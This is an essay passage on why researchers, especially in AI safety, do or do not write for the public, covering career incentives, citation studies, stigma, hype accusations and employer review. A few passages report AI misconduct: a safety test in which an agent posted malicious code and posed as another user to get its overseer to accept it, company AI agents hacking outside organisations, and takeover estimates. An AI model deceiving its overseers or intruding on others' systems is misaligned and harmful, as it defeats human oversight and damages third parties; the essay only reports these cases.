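Singh, Farjalla and colleagues surveyed 634 established researchers and 458 students in 55 countries for *Researcher engagement in policy deemed societally beneficial yet unrewarded* (2019). They asked how much research, teaching, service and engagement each benefited society, and how much institutions rewarded them. Most respondents thought engagement was highly beneficial, but the most common answer about its reward was "slightly rewarded". They rated research nearly the opposite way, as highly rewarded but slightly to moderately beneficial. Yet 81% of the 315 institutions examined included engagement or something similar in their mission statements or strategies.

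In the survey, respondents whose institutions assessed engagement said the institutions mostly looked at how many activities someone had done and how prominent these were. Only 30% of established researchers said their institutions considered what the activities had achieved.

Singh and colleagues recruited partly through mailing lists for ecologists and conservation biologists, and asked mainly about policy work rather than popular writing. They also measured perceptions, as most research on this subject does. *Do Researchers Benefit Career-wise from Involvement in International Policy Guideline Development?* (2025) criticizes studies of policy work for relying on perceptions. People may be wrong about what their employers reward, but they choose how to spend their time based on what they believe.

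In the publisher Sage's survey of more than 1,800 social scientists, which Knowledgespeak reported, 92% thought the ultimate goal of research was to benefit society, but only 68% thought the leaders of their institutions agreed.

### The Sagan effect

Some researchers fear that popular writing will count against them. The term "Sagan effect" refers both to the belief that scientists who are popular with the public are weaker researchers and to the penalty that may follow.

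The television series *Cosmos* (1980) made the astronomer Carl Sagan one of the best-known scientists in the United States. Harvard had refused him tenure in the 1960s, and the National Academy of Sciences refused him membership in the 1990s. Jared Diamond, a biologist and Academy member, described the Academy's decision in *Kinship With The Stars*, relying on press reports because he had missed the annual meeting where it was made. Sagan was among the 60 candidates with the most votes in a postal ballot, which is normally enough for election. Someone then challenged his election at the meeting, so he needed two thirds of the votes there, but more than a third went against him. Diamond could recall only one other candidate in two decades whom members had rejected this way.

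Sagan's opponents talked about procedure and about his research, which they considered thin. Diamond suspected that the real reason was television, but the matter was secret and members may have had different reasons. The Harvard decision is even harder to attribute to fame, because it came more than ten years before *Cosmos*. Sagan's biographer Michael Shermer found that he averaged about one peer-reviewed paper a month over his career. He therefore hadn't given up research, though the count doesn't measure the papers' quality. *The Case for the Science Popularizer*, a 2024 article from the academy's own institution, the National Academies, calls him "an accomplished and prolific scholar".

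The best-known test of the belief comes from France. In *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*, Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues (2008) matched the annual reports of 3,659 scientists at the CNRS, the national research organisation, with their publications. Scientists who did at least one popular activity between 2004 and 2006 published 2.38 papers a year, compared with 2.28 for the whole group. The least cited quarter were, if anything, slightly less likely to popularise than the rest. So the belief was wrong about the CNRS, at least if papers and citations are a fair measure of a scientist.

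The link between popularising and citations does not show that popularising makes anyone a better scientist. Journalists look for well-known scientists, and appearing in the press went with a much better citation record, while helping at open days did not. Some people also have more energy for everything. About 20% of Jensen and colleagues' sample popularised, taught and worked with industry, compared with the 14% expected if the three were unrelated. Senior scientists have teams that keep producing results while they give interviews. When Jensen and colleagues compared scientists of the same rank, age and field, citations no longer predicted who popularised. They thought that contact with the public might also improve research, but doubted that this was the main explanation.

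The same problem makes it hard to learn anything about k. An energetic scientist may write more papers and more popular articles than a colleague, and still lose a paper for every few articles. Scientific American's *Scientists Should Speak Out More* describes a 13-country survey by Peter Bentley and Svein Kyvik, which also found that academics who wrote for the public produced more academic papers. They worked 49.3 hours a week, versus 47.8 for the others, which suggests that at least part of their extra output came from extra hours.

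Jensen and colleagues also checked whether popularising hurt scientists' chances of promotion. Of 586 candidates for a senior post, 179 succeeded. Other things being equal, candidates who popularised had about one and a half times the odds of promotion, but the estimate was so imprecise that the difference could easily be chance. This offers some reassurance to scientists in a similar position. But CNRS researchers already have permanent jobs and no teaching duties, and the data would not include a young scientist whom a hiring committee had rejected for appearing on television too often.

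Reports of penalties come mostly from individuals. The Scientific American article surveyed 190 prominent science communicators and got 81 replies. Many said that outreach had helped them, others had mixed experiences, and a few had suffered badly. One, whom the article calls Roger Smith, had grant applications rejected by reviewers who complained about his "overexposed" work. He turned down a second TED talk and closed his laboratory to the press. Because the survey covered people who still communicated regularly, it would have missed most scientists who had stopped because of such penalties.

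Susana Martinez-Conde's head of department complained about her popular writing in a year when she had published 13 academic papers. AbiGhannam and Dudo, who tell this story in *Understanding high-achieving publicly engaged scientists' commitment to engage*, also interviewed 13 winners and finalists of an American award for early-career scientists who engage with the public. These scientists protected themselves by publishing more research than they needed to and by choosing carefully which colleagues to tell about their public work. If many scientists publish extra research for this reason, the Sagan effect could help explain why popularisers publish more.

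AbiGhannam and Dudo also cite research by Simone Rödder, which found that scientists accept a colleague's fame more readily if the colleague has done credible research, holds a prominent position and waits for the media to call. An expert who sends an article to a magazine has approached the media first, and a junior expert also lacks the prominent position. None of this evidence is about AI researchers, and nobody seems to have tested whether they punish popular colleagues more or less than astronomers do.

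### Whether publicity brings citations

If publicity brought citations, a popular article could be worth the effort for a researcher's career, because committees already count citations. Papers that people tweet about are cited more. *Twitter Predicts Citation Rates of Ecological Research* found this in 1,599 papers, and six of the eight such studies in *The Use of Twitter by Medical Journals* found a link. But people both tweet about and cite papers they find interesting, so only an experiment can show whether the tweets themselves increase citations.

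Two randomised trials found that tweeting papers increases their citations. Jessica Luc and colleagues (2021), in *Does Tweeting Improve Citations?*, had a network of surgeons tweet half of 112 papers on thoracic surgery. A year later, those papers had gained 3.1 citations on average, compared with 0.7 for the others. Ricardo Ladeiras-Lopes and colleagues (2022) ran a similar trial with almost 700 papers from heart journals and found that the tweeted papers had a 12% higher citation rate after more than two years.

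Other studies found no clear effect on citations. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024), biologists with large Twitter followings, repeatedly picked five papers from the same month of the same journal and tweeted one at random, until they had tweeted 110. Right after the tweet, those papers were downloaded 2.6 to 3.9 times as often as the rest. Three years later they had 7% or 12% more citations, depending on the database, a difference within the range of chance. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* covered 162 cardiology papers, and the median paper had one citation after a year, whether or not it was promoted. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, the journal's account posted once about each of 89 papers and not about 88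 others. The posts didn't increase visits to the website, so it's unsurprising that citations didn't rise either.

These results conflict less than they seem to. A gain of about 10% in citations would fit Ladeiras-Lopes and colleagues' result, and Branch and colleagues could have missed a gain that small with only 110 papers. Only the trial in thoracic surgery suggests a much larger gain. A 10% gain would take a researcher from 40 citations to 44, which is unlikely to change a committee's decision.

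Tweets are also a poor proxy for articles written for the general public. An older study of newspaper coverage comes closer. David Phillips and colleagues (1991) found that medical papers covered by the *New York Times* received 73% more citations in the first year than similar papers it had not covered. During a strike in 1978, the newspaper's staff kept preparing an edition that never reached readers, and the medical papers they picked for it got no such boost. This suggests that the coverage itself raised citations, rather than journalists picking papers that would have been cited more anyway. But only a handful of papers fell within the strike, and scientists today have many other ways to hear about new research.

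### The dispute over "publish or perish"

AI safety researchers have argued about whether to write for outsiders at all. The best-known exchange followed David Krueger's 2023 post *Publish or perish*, in which he urged researchers outside universities to write up their work for machine learning venues. He wanted them to reach other scientists, but most of the arguments also apply to writing for the general public.

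Krueger thought that people who wrote only for their own circle were missing readers with valuable expertise, just as the wider field was becoming interested in safety. He thought those who didn't know how to write papers could learn or hire someone, and he suggested that funders make grants conditional on work that outsiders can read. More cynically, he suggested that not publishing protects researchers from competition, because anyone interested in the topic has to talk to them and nobody more skilled comes along to criticize their work.

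One commenter, who worked on alignment and neuroscience, objected that thousands of people already have jobs that depend on producing papers. Preparing work for a conference might cut some people's research by half or more, and could push them towards topics that reviewers like. The commenter argued that climate modellers should spend most of their time improving their models and talk to each other in jargon, because others will explain the results. The commenter had reached many neuroscientists through blog posts and conversations without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on the subject.

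Another commenter defended Krueger, arguing that publication is a public good, so researchers who consider only their own benefit will publish too little. Researchers who never face reviewers can also convince themselves that they are making progress when they are unknowingly repeating earlier work.

The defender's argument fits the university researcher in the earlier invented example, and the critic's fits the worried researcher. Both types surely exist. The two sides disagree about facts, such as how many hours the writing takes and how often an outsider contributes something useful, and neither had figures.

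Krueger's weakest argument is the one about avoiding competition. Several people pointed out that forum posts are free to read, and that someone who publishes only there risks losing credit for an idea. One thought it much more likely that researchers exaggerate the burden of writing papers because they find it boring. That person had defended the researchers' sincerity but later accepted Krueger's advice, reasoning that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and that this time had come because powerful AI was approaching.

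Critics' strongest argument against writing accessible explanations is that someone else will do it. Academics who work on safety explain ideas from the forums to their machine learning colleagues as part of their normal work. Fewer people have a job that requires them to explain the same ideas to a school-leaver or a hospital manager.

### What writers gain

Popular writing can bring an expert benefits other than promotion, such as new recruits to the field. The clearest case of recruitment is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Transformer, many of today's most prominent safety researchers credit their decision to join the field to his writing, which included essays on existential risk and a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. Recruits may matter more than citations to an author who wants more people to work on a problem.

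Popular writing can also give researchers influence. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Elon Musk recommended it to his Twitter followers in 2014. A few months later Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety, though the book was not the only source of his worries about AI. In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published the scenario *AI 2027*. The following month, US Vice President JD Vance told a *New York Times* columnist that he had read it.

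Writing can also lead to jobs and money. Chris Olah, who has no university degree, became known for blog posts that explained neural networks, and later did research at Google and OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, after OpenAI fired him, and started an investment fund of the same name. A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion.

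Sceptics have done well too. Arvind Narayanan, a computer science professor at Princeton, gave a talk in 2019 on how to recognise "AI snake oil", and the slides spread widely online. He and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor turned the idea into a newsletter and a book, and *Time* named both of them among the 100 most influential people in AI in 2023.

These cases are easy to find because the people are famous, which makes them a biased sample. A list like this omits someone who wrote a careful introduction that 300 people read and then went back to research. The list also doesn't show what the successful writers would have achieved without writing. Olah's posts were good because he understood neural networks, and employers might have noticed his understanding without the posts.

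Popular writing usually earns little. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, surveyed its members and other authors in 2023 and found that the median author had earned $2,000 from books in the previous year. Newsletters can pay more steadily, but a writer needs many readers first. If 3% of 3,000 subscribers pay $8 a month, the writer earns $8,640 a year before fees, but few researchers who write an occasional post have 3,000 subscribers.

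The average gain is misleading when very few writers make much money. If one writer in 200 makes £100,000 and the others make nothing, the average gain is £500, but the typical gain is zero. Someone with savings or a secure job can take that risk more easily than someone whose contract ends soon.

### Students, professors and independent researchers

Doctoral students who want a university career have the strongest reasons to wait before writing for the public. Their next post depends on a few papers, so b is high, and they have no reputation yet to protect them from the Sagan effect. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, himself a famous popular writer, told Scientific American that an assistant professor who writes books for a general audience will probably not get tenure at a research university. Daniel Gilbert of Harvard, another well-known popular writer, was a full professor before he started,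 and he told the magazine that he would not advise untenured colleagues to do it. *Astronomers' and Physicists' Attitudes Toward Education & Public Outreach* (2018), a survey, also found that the link between career worries and doing less outreach was strongest among the youngest respondents.

However, a student who waits for tenure before writing for the public will wait more than a decade, through a doctorate, one or two temporary posts and six years on the tenure track. For a student who expects powerful AI before then, that would be too late for the explanation to matter. Advising researchers to wait also leaves public writing to senior professors, few of whom are women or ethnic minorities. Some minority scientists have the opposite problem, since their institutions press them to appear in public whether they want to or not.

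Popular writing may help a student who plans to work in government, policy or journalism, because employers there may value a clear article more than another conference paper. A student can also lower the risk by writing with a tenured supervisor, as Kapoor did, because colleagues who disapprove can complain to the supervisor, who has little to fear from them.

One more paper makes little difference to a tenured professor's job security, so b is lower and the model predicts more time spent on explanations. The French data fit this prediction. Other things being equal, scientists popularised more as they rose in rank, though less as they got older. Yoshua Bengio had already shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, when he began to blog about AI risk in 2023. Editors are also keener to publish people like him. But senior researchers have many other demands on their time, and the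 curse of knowledge may be worse for someone who learned the basics decades ago.

Independent researchers have no promotion committee, and a popular article may bring them readers, donors or a job offer. But they often have to apply for their next grant within a year, and an introduction for beginners won't prove to a grantmaker that they can do original research. They also lack the title and institution that help an editor decide whether to publish someone they don't know.

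## Fear of sounding alarmist, and doubts about addressing the public

Some experts have time to write and no promotion at stake, yet say nothing in public about AI risk. They may fear that colleagues will take them for cranks, or doubt that telling the public does any good.

### How the worry became respectable

From the 1950s on, AI researchers several times promised machines with human abilities, and funders twice cut back sharply when the machines did not arrive. Many researchers learned to avoid the subject, and warnings that such machines could be dangerous sounded to them like more exaggeration. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

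David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies what goes on inside AI models, compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Some of the suspicion came from the subject's association with LessWrong, which hosted much of the early discussion alongside posts about transhumanism. Krueger wrote there that some of the site's claims made established academics think its members were overconfident beginners. A researcher who once worked in a large technology company's AI lab recalled that raising the subject was a faux pas even over lunch, partly because it implied that the group's own work might be harmful.

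A taboo like this can last even when many people privately disagree with it. Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how, using the example of a riot. The same reasoning applies to researchers. Suppose 100 of them are all worried about AI. One will speak up regardless, a second will speak once one colleague has, a third once two have, and so on until all 100 have spoken. But if the second researcher waits for two colleagues instead of one, the first speaks and nobody follows. The two groups have almost the same opinions, but an outsider would think that everyone in the first was worried and that the second had just one alarmist.

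In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by a long list of people, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. In the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the centre acknowledged that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to make the number of experts who took them seriously "common knowledge", meaning that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. A researcher who would speak only after 50 colleagues had done so could now find their names on the list.

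Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that the sentence was short because a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. Two months before the statement, some experts who shared the fear had rejected an open letter's call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The signatories listed in the centre's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include three winners of the Turing Award and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none of Meta's leaders. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the release, expressed the hope of moving existential risk further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions people can hold without seeming extreme.

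The one-sentence statement took only a minute to sign and included no reasons for the worry. Signatories could now admit to the worry more easily, but anyone who wanted the public to understand it still had to explain it in an article.

By late 2026 experts were saying much more than was in the statement. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. The post passed 150 million views, according to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10%.

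In November, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton hosted three evenings of lectures for a general audience. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* advertised them as open to people in Toronto and online. The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his estimate that an AI takeover within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Christiano explained that in a takeover, AI systems would be in charge, and a person who wanted to stop them would have as much chance as one person trying to stop the US military.

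The lectures included the kind of examples newcomers need. The journalist Shivaune Field reports in *'Sock puppets'* (2026) that Christiano described a safety test in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code, then posed as another user to persuade the human in charge of the software to accept it. Hinton compared supervising a more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult.

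### Who can speak without embarrassment

Christiano had been head of safety at a US government AI centre and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Hinton is one of the most cited computer scientists alive. Nobody is likely to dismiss either of them as an outsider, so the fact that they can speak freely doesn't mean a doctoral student can.

At some companies the stigma may even have reversed. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*). In a workplace like that, people who think the fear of extinction is silly might be the ones who keep quiet. But Coxon also said that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" while admitting fear in private. If so, they still fear the public's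 opinion even though they no longer fear their colleagues'. Hubinger and Marks confirmed that staff were afraid, but not that they hide it.

In universities the topic has gained more respect than the tone. Saphra now calls safety research a "super, super hot topic", and applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. Yet when a reporter for UW News' *Q&A* (2026) asked five academics at the University of Washington about recent incidents in which companies' AI agents had hacked into outside organisations, several were concerned about the hacks but wary of the language. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist, was alarmed by complex systems running without standard safeguards, and not by "hypothetical risks from an anthropomorphized runaway AI". A young researcher could probably write for the public about poorly secured agents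 without annoying colleagues like these. An article about extinction would be a bigger gamble, particularly as few AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry. (Five people at one university are only an illustration, of course.)

Nobody seems to have measured the stigma over time. A good survey would ask researchers every year how worried they are and how worried they think their colleagues are, because a large gap between the two answers would mean that people were still hiding their views.

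Even without any stigma, someone who warns about an unlikely disaster will probably look foolish later, even if the warning was accurate. Suppose a researcher correctly says that there is a 10% chance of disaster within ten years. There is a 90% chance that the disaster does not happen, and many people will then remember the researcher as an alarmist. If it does happen, there may be no survivors to admit that the researcher was right. Researchers can avoid the embarrassment by saying nothing or by wording their warnings too vaguely to check.

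### The charge of hype

Researchers who warn about AI used to risk looking like cranks. Now they also risk looking like salespeople, because critics say that frightening claims advertise how powerful a company's product is. VandeHei and Allen report that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic want to raise their valuations and invite regulation that suits leading companies. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for a British campaign group, Jones (2026) calls this tactic "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that promotes a technology. Jones also complains that journalists repeat round numbers such as 10% without asking for evidence, and that talk of extinction masks everyday harms such as copyright theft.

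Transformer describes a related tactic, "safety-washing", in which a company's leaders warn that powerful AI could be catastrophic, then argue that they must build it quickly before less careful people do. This argument for letting the company carry on gets stronger as the technology seems scarier.

The charge fits some speakers better than others. A chief executive who owns shares benefits from seeming to control something powerful, but Coxon said he had left two months before his shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. His warning may have hurt the company, since The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that it could complicate Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. VandeHei and Allen also spoke privately with dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly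 frightened.

Many of the warnings are probably sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and an employer can profit from an employee's honest fear. A self-serving warning can also be true. Chirag Shah, one of the Washington academics, partly agreed with critics who say the companies are creating a scare to distract people from present harms, but he still thought the hacks were real and might prove more devastating. Noah Smith, another of the five, complained that the public had heard that "the beast got out of the cage" but knew too little about the cage. To judge the risk, people need a careful, accessible explanation of what tools and permissions the system had.

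Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, thought Coxon's post might be the first AI warning to reach the mainstream, but called it vague and more likely to cause anxiety than change. The post named no project that someone could stop and gave no example of leaders ignoring a danger. An arts reporter asked Forlini in a group chat what to do about the coming apocalypse, and the post offered no guidance. An expert who answers that question with evidence can also better rebut the charge of hype, though the charge may discourage that expert from writing at all.

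### Abuse and threats

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often AI researchers suffer abuse after speaking in public. Surveys in other fields suggest that the danger is real when the subject is politically charged. In 2021 *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had spoken to the media about COVID-19, and 15% had received death threats. The campaign group Global Witness surveyed 468 climate scientists in 2023, and 39% reported online abuse related to their work. Scientists who had suffered abuse were probably more willing to respond, so the true shares may be lower.

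For AI experts, the evidence is limited to individual cases. *The Verge* reported in 2021 that Timnit Gebru, who had criticised large language models, faced a campaign of online harassment after her very public departure from Google. Coxon's critics attacked his motives. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon's fear was sincere but portrayed him as a long-standing believer whose network had orchestrated the publicity. This was criticism rather than harassment, but the prospect of strangers scrutinising their friendships would deter many people who have never been threatened.

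In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old who, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, had written about existential risk and reportedly carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. The attack made experts worry that their own warnings might encourage someone violent.

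### Whether addressing the public helps

For years, many people in AI safety deliberately avoided addressing the public. They thought a few well-placed experts could do more by talking to companies and officials, and that publicity might start a race to build the technology. They had some reason to worry about a race, since Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer. Readers can learn from the book both that AI may be dangerous and that whoever builds it first will be very powerful.

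This argument is much weaker now. Companies are already racing, investors know what is at stake, and another introduction for general readers will not tell either group anything new.

The commentator Anton Leicht worries instead that a badly run popular movement could ruin what he sees as AI safety's two great assets, the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation. To draw crowds, he argues, campaigners would have to take up causes such as stopping data centres, and the resulting laws might not address existential risk. He also doubts that experts can address the "lowest common denominator" on this subject. He thinks non-experts lack the background to contribute much, and that people are "just not that good" at closing that gap.

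Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, replied that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that whoever takes part will shape the result. If experts keep quiet, other people will explain AI to the public. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million. John Sherman, a former television producer who campaigns on existential risk, argues for starting with what people already care about, such as their children or their jobs. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, so campaigners who talk about nothing else may reach few people.

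Sherman's own case shows the danger of firing people up. The Center for AI Safety hired him to direct public engagement and parted with him about two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. Transformer notes that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to comparable violence against oil executives, and suggests that organised politics gives angry people a better way to act. The comparison is loose, because few climate scientists predict that everyone will be dead in ten years.

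Most of these objections are to campaigning. A writer can describe how testers found a model deceiving them, and why some experts are unimpressed, without asking anyone to join a movement. Leicht's remark about missing background knowledge is even a reason to write such an article. His objection still partly applies, because writers cannot control how others use their work, and campaigners are likely to quote the most alarming paragraph.

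### How Americans see AI scientists

Whether experts should speak also depends on whether people will trust them. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked American adults from a national probability panel to rate scientists on 13 five-point items covering credibility, prudence, lack of bias, willingness to correct mistakes, and benefit to society. They asked 1,555 people about AI science in February 2024 and 1,716 in February 2025. They had asked 1,538 people the same questions about climate science in November 2023.

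AI scientists scored worse overall than climate scientists or scientists in general, in both years. These are some of the averages, with higher scores more favourable:

| Item | AI, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 | Science in general, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
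| Benefit me | 3.34 | 3.29 | 3.88 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to prudence, especially a belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. That item had the lowest score in both years and the largest gap with climate science (0.66 points). But the gap in trustworthiness was almost as large (0.65), and it was the larger of the two when AI science was compared with science in general. People seem to consider AI scientists competent but not trustworthy.

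The survey did not separate people who build AI from people who study its dangers. The public might distrust safety researchers as it does builders, or might trust them more because they share its main concern. It is also unclear how readers respond to experts who work for an AI company and warn about its products.

The results on polarisation are more encouraging. Liberals rated climate science 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but the gap for AI was 0.48 in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. Dror Walter told the Annenberg Public Policy Center in *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI had not become politicised in the United States, "at least not yet". Experts can still explain AI risk to both parties, which is a reason to do it soon and carefully, since experts who tie the subject to one party could lose the other. The figures predate 2026, when AI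 became a much bigger political issue.

### The argument over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book for general readers on 16 September 2025, and it reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, everyone on Earth will die. Colleagues who shared much of their concern soon began to state their disagreements publicly.

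Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that the first two parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were the best available explanation of the basic case for a general audience, and that he would happily recommend the book to lay readers. He also found the last part pretty bad, thought the book ignored crucial counterarguments, and was not persuaded of its thesis. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a round-up by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, includes several other readers who praised some parts and regretted others.

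Some supporters of the book were exasperated by the way experts discussed it. They argued that the public rarely pays attention to a subject like this, and that the book had a title people would remember. But the people who knew most about the danger talked about scenarios, probabilities and weak chapters, and the supporters thought this would lead an outsider to conclude that the matter was complicated and probably less worrying than it had seemed. They wanted experts to help get the public's attention first and save the details for later.

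The argument is stronger than it sounds, because accurate caveats can mislead. To use invented figures, suppose the authors put the chance of catastrophe at 95%, a critic puts it at 25%, and a reader starts at 1%. The critic truthfully writes that the book's thesis is wrong. The reader concludes that experts have debunked it and stays at 1%, without learning that the critic sees a 25% chance that everyone dies, which would be the worst emergency in history.

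In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon, one of the people who run LessWrong, wrote that many complaints about the book were not about what it says. Raemon doubted that the people complaining disagreed much with its core thesis, which is a conditional claim about what happens if someone builds superintelligence. Raemon was less confident than the authors but thought the title was probably true, and saw nothing wrong with authors saying what they believe.

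Critics reasonably object that an expert who sees a 25% chance that AI kills everyone, but joins others in saying that it will, is deceiving people. The public has little reason to believe experts except that they say what they think. If it came out that safety researchers had agreed to hide their doubts for publicity, the accusation that they hype the risk would be true.

The doubts also affect what people should do. Stopping development is almost the only sensible policy at 95%, but at 25% much depends on which methods and safeguards developers use, so research, testing and regulation look more worthwhile. Mowshowitz reports that Shlegeris expects important changes before superintelligence arrives, which could alter the outcome. A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, named three questions the book had not settled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI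 would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Readers who never hear about these questions miss most of what experts disagree about.

Where a caveat appears also matters. On a forum whose members all take the danger seriously, it makes sense to discuss the remaining disagreements. Critics can reasonably say they were writing for those members, but it is also reasonable for supporters to answer that journalists read the forums too.

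*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, by Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020), reported five experiments and found that giving a range around a figure lowered people's trust only slightly. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice (2020), found that reports of disagreement among experts tended to do more damage than reports of technical uncertainty. Neither paper was about AI risk, but an author who writes "between 5% and 50%" may likewise lose little trust, while a public quarrel between authors and critics may do both of them more harm.

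It is unclear whether colleagues' caveats reduced the book's momentum. It was a bestseller, and most of its potential readers had never heard of the forums. Some may simply not have liked it. Transformer's *Book Review* called it a chore to read, and Collier's *More Was Possible* found it more accessible than the authors' earlier work but less coherent, with premises they had not fully explained. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* held that all that matters about such a book is whether it is correct.

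People tend to believe that the message they agree with is also the better publicity, which is suspiciously convenient. Scott Alexander noted in *Book Review* that moderates think a cautious tone preserves access to universities and government, while Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing. Soares argues in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a concern, and then treat it as shameful themselves. He suspects that many experts feel uncomfortable saying something radical and mistake that discomfort for evidence that the audience would react badly. He may be right, but people who enjoy being blunt can make the opposite mistake. One colleague replied that confidence helps, but that a speaker should not act as if a belief were obvious when the audience does not find it obvious.

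When Hubinger responded to Coxon a year later, he began by saying that Coxon was correct, then gave his own estimate and added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Forlini thought this quick agreement helped convey how serious the matter was, although the recent hacks had also made people readier to listen. Even with the qualification about Anthropic, Hubinger's reply was clearly not reassuring.

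## What employers allow their researchers to say

Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he publicly agreed with Coxon, who had just left. But researchers at AI companies usually need approval before they publish anything about their work, and their contracts limit what they can say even after they leave.

### How a company reviews a draft

AI companies rarely describe their pre-publication review, in which they decide what their staff may publish. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from former employees and leaked documents.

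A draft usually goes first to the author's colleagues and manager, who look for mistakes. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously to Transformer for fear of retaliation, said drafts there then went to an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff. They combed through papers and blog posts for anything that might reflect badly on the company. Comments from outside the research team were mostly about how the work would look rather than whether it was right. The author then revises the draft until the reviewers approve it, delay it or turn it down.

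According to Transformer, review became heavier around 2022, when OpenAI and DeepMind began to turn their research into products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, recalled being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure but suspected that this would be harder now.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how long review takes. In 2020 Jeff Dean, then head of AI at Google, told staff that the company required two weeks to review a paper. He was explaining why Google had objected to a paper by Timnit Gebru and others, which reviewers had received a day before its deadline. That same month, Reuters reported that Google had asked some authors to "strike a positive tone". In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some strategically important papers for six months. Even a two-week review rules out most articles that respond to the news,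 though it matters little for a paper that took a year to write.

Companies review drafts for several reasons. They want to protect trade secrets. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it cited both competition and safety as reasons for not disclosing the model's size or training methods. Details of a company's defences could help someone steal a model, and an exact account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon could help someone else do the same. Lawyers also worry that a researcher's frank sentence about a known danger will be used as evidence in a lawsuit.

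These are good reasons to check a paper that reports new results. They are weaker for a plain explanation of published research, which need not contain secrets or dangerous instructions. But the legal risk remains, and so does the worry about appearances, which probably grows with the audience. Specialists already know that nobody can fully explain why a model behaves as it does, but if an employee of the company that sells the model said so in a newspaper, it could become a headline.

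Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for advanced AI, left the company in October 2024. He wrote at the time that some limits on publishing were reasonable in a company, and that he had helped to write OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him. So many people now reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important.

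### Articles that nobody starts

Transformer's anonymous source said that review also shaped which projects people were willing to take on. Someone who expects a refusal will ask, "Why would I pour all this time into it?"

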